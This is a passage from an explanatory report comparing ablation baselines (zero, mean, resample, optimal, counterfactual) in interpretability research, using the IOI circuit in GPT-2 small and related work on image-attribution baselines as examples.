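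They attribute the difference to what the model does without the right information. After mean ablation it can still guess, and is right 33% of the time. An activation taken from another athlete pushes it towards that athlete's sport, so it is right 0% of the time. The lower score therefore reflects wrong information rather than a greater loss of information. Ablating the circuit destroyed performance with both methods, which supports the original claim that the circuit is where the model recalls the sport.

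Giving one component a natural value also doesn't guarantee that the whole state is natural. Grant and colleagues proved this for combinations of two natural activations. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that patching tends to keep a model closer to its normal states than ablation does. This is plausible when the patched value comes from a text that differs in one word, but much less so when it comes from a randomly drawn text.

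### An average over which inputs?

Mean ablation suits questions about input-specific information, but what counts as specific depends on the reference distribution. An average over IOI sentences still carries the information that a name comes next. An average over ordinary web text mostly lacks it, and Miller and colleagues agreed with a commenter on their post that this average should work about as well as zero ablation for finding the components that signal that a name comes next. The commenter also pointed out that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless the researcher says what the mean is over.

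The number of inputs matters too. If a researcher estimates the mean from $n$ random inputs, the average squared distance between the original output and its replacement is

$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $V$ is again the average squared length of $\delta(x)$. With $n = 1$ this is resample ablation, at $2V$, and with a very large $n$ it is true mean ablation, at $V$. A mean over four inputs is still a quarter of the way from the second to the first.

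This seems to have affected a well-known result. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the heads outside it with averages. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% only with averages over about four prompts, and got higher scores with more. They suspect that averages over so few prompts still carry traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. (A version of the code that divides the prompts among the sentence templates may explain the small number, though it isn't the code that Wang and colleagues ran.)

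Even with a large sample, the mean may not be a natural value, as the second toy example showed. If a component's outputs fall into separate clusters, it is worth plotting them before using their mean.

### Zero, when the part will really be absent

When an engineer intends to delete a component, zero ablation shows exactly how the smaller model will behave, because that model will receive nothing from the component. The usual objection, that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value, therefore doesn't apply. One commenter on the forum post argued that zero ablation also suits the scientific question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, because a part left out of the construction contributes nothing.

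An engineer can also delete a head without replacing its output with zero, by adding its average output to the layer's bias. This requires storing only one vector. If the average is the same at every position, the pruned model behaves exactly as it would under mean ablation. A fitted constant could be added to the bias instead. Zero is the right baseline only if nobody intends to add such a constant.

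Zero ablation is also better at showing whether a model needs a part than at showing what the part does. Park and colleagues set groups of roughly five to ten heads to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced its scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks to 0, from as high as 66.2 on one of them. Zeroing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered that 66.2 only to 59.0. Zeroing the trivia heads probably disrupted something that any task requires, rather than something specific to mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads did little harm and sometimes raised the score.

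Setting everything outside a circuit to zero can do surprisingly little damage. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have few connections, and replaces pruned parts with their average over the training text. A follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that using zeros instead usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss. Earlier work on a different model found that circuits need more components with zeros than with means. Which baseline gives smaller circuits evidently depends on the model and the task.

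Setting other components to zero can help a small set produce a prediction, partly because it removes contributions against that prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counted single neurons and single channels of attention heads in a model built like GPT-2 small. Eight of these were enough to produce a typical prediction with all others at that position set to zero, whereas eight random ones never were in 115 predictions. But contributions against the predicted token added up to twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing nearly everything removes most of these opposing contributions, so the eight components have less to outweigh than in the intact model. The test is therefore a good way to find which components could produce the token alone, but a poor way to find which ones decide it when the whole model runs.

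### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts, because "the ablation determines the task". Two ablations can therefore give different circuits that are both correct. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should ablate with zeros. If the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name, they should ablate with the mean over IOI-like sentences.

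Miller and colleagues give a case in which overlooking this led to a wrong verdict. Conmy and colleagues had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program. They defined the correct circuit as the connections needed for full performance under zero ablation, but their algorithms searched with resampling. Some information the program uses is the same in every input. Resampling leaves it intact, so it could not show that the connections carrying this information were needed. Two of the algorithms also ablated whole components, although the target was a set of connections. The algorithms seemed fairly weak, but once Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three found the correct circuits perfectly.

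*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* avoids a similar mismatch by using mean ablation for its main tests, because its method for finding circuits splits activations around a mean. It uses zero ablation only as a check.

In the comments, one reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheap approximation to resampling. A reply noted that resampling costs no more and biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader, it turned out, had been thinking of a third quantity, the average prediction over many resampled runs. In this report's notation, the three are

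$$M\big(x;\, \mathbb{E}[a(X')]\big), \qquad M\big(x;\, a(x')\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[M(x;\, a(X'))\big]$$

The losses differ widely for the second toy component. Mean ablation had a loss of 425, while single resampled runs, which output −5 or 5, had an average loss of 50. Averaging those outputs over many runs gives 0, which has a loss of 25.

That is lower than the 29 of optimal ablation. It doesn't contradict Li and Janson's proof, which concerns the loss of single runs, each with one replacement value. But it shows that their answer is unique only if "the model without the component" has to be a single run of the model. If the question is what one could predict from the remaining components without knowing this one's output, the average over many runs may be better, though it takes more compute and may give a prediction that no single run would give.

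The same reader suggested "pessimal" ablation, which uses the most damaging replacement, for questions about the worst case. This is the reverse of optimal ablation and needs a limit on the allowed values. In the first toy example, inserting a million would produce an enormous loss from which we would learn nothing about the component.

A study can also combine baselines that answer different questions. *Beyond Importance* measures how much a model's output changes when a component receives another input's activation, then subtracts the change caused by deleting the component. It classifies components with a positive difference as carrying content. In GPT-2 small, the difference was positive for the two groups of components it focused on, whether deletion meant setting activations to zero or to their mean. Part of the difference from mean ablation may not reflect content, since swapping in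 another input's activation usually changes the output more than substituting the mean does.

Two baselines can disagree because one of them answers the question badly, rather than because they answer different questions. An average over four prompts defines the same task as an average over four hundred, but is a noisier estimate. Similarly, if a baseline puts the network in a state it never enters, the resulting damage isn't part of any task a researcher would knowingly choose.

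### An older dispute about missing pixels

Researchers who explain image classifiers had much the same argument earlier. Attribution methods score how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and many of them compare the image with a baseline image that stands for missing input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines the choice of baseline for integrated gradients, a method that borrows from game theory. A player can be left out of a coalition, as a gene can be left out of an animal, but a classifier needs a value for every pixel, so no part of its input can be missing in that sense.

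The article's example is a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For this model, a baseline of zero would represent an emergency instead of missing data. The method also multiplies each score by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a blood sugar of zero would get a score of zero. For the same reason, a black baseline image hides the importance of black pixels. Drawing many baselines from the training data avoids this problem but requires choosing a distribution, much as mean ablation does. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

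*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$, while adding random noise $\xi_i$ changes it by $w_i \xi_i$. Zeroing therefore favours attribution methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and adding noise favours those that use the gradient alone, though neither group of methods is wrong about the model.

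One study compared two common tests using real classifiers and 11 baselines. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the most important pixels first. Deletion ranked the attribution methods very differently depending on the baseline. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so the stability may reflect how the classifier handles strange images. Insertion resembles testing a circuit with the rest of the network replaced, which suggests that agreement between baselines in such tests deserves some suspicion.

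Picard and colleagues also found that, among the standard baselines, those that removed more information produced less natural images. A generative model can fill gaps with realistic content, but if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, filling the background with new snow leaves that cue in place. A matched partner sentence can likewise retain the cue that a language model uses.

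The trade-off carries over only partly. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all remove everything that a component conveyed about the input, so switching from zero to the mean can produce a more natural state without keeping any of that information. The trade-off does appear with counterfactual ablation, which often produces a natural-looking state because it keeps the information that the original and counterfactual inputs share.

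Picard and colleagues argue that a baseline should depend on the model and not on the image, and they construct one by searching for an image that produces zero activations just before the classifier's last layer. Optimal ablation also fits a constant to the model, but it fits it to a task too, so the constant can supply a default that is useful for that task. To look for such a default, a researcher could check which answers the constant promotes by itself. Picard and colleagues ran a similar check by giving the classifier images made only of a baseline, and it confidently predicted a class for most of the standard baselines.

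### Four questions about one head

Suppose a researcher wants to study head 9.9, the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small. The table lists four questions they might ask.

| Question | Baseline | Measure | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the head pass on who the indirect object is? | its output on the same sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary" | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "Alice", and both separately | the rule for making partners; the direction of the patch |
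| Does it help the model choose a name at all? | its mean over ordinary text | log of the total probability of all names | the texts, how many, and whether the mean varies by position |
| How well could the model do the task without the head's information? | the optimal constant, fitted on IOI prompts | divergence from the intact predictions on new prompts | the fitting procedure; the mix of answers; which names the constant promotes |
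| Can an engineer delete the head? | zero, or a constant moved into the bias | loss on IOI and on ordinary text | which of the two; what else the engineer deletes |

The measure has to change with the baseline. For the first question, the usual difference between "Mary" and "John" would miss the push towards "Alice". For the second, any difference between two names would miss components that raise all names equally, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. In every case the researcher should also report the spread across prompts, because an average can easily hide extreme values. When Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit, it recovered more than 10,000% of the logit difference on some prompts.

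The same number can mean different things in different rows. Swapping in the head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, because other heads can still produce the answer. A similarly small loss in the last row would be a good reason to delete the head. In the first row, the head might still carry a name despite the small loss, so the researcher would have to repeat the patch with the backup heads held at their original outputs.
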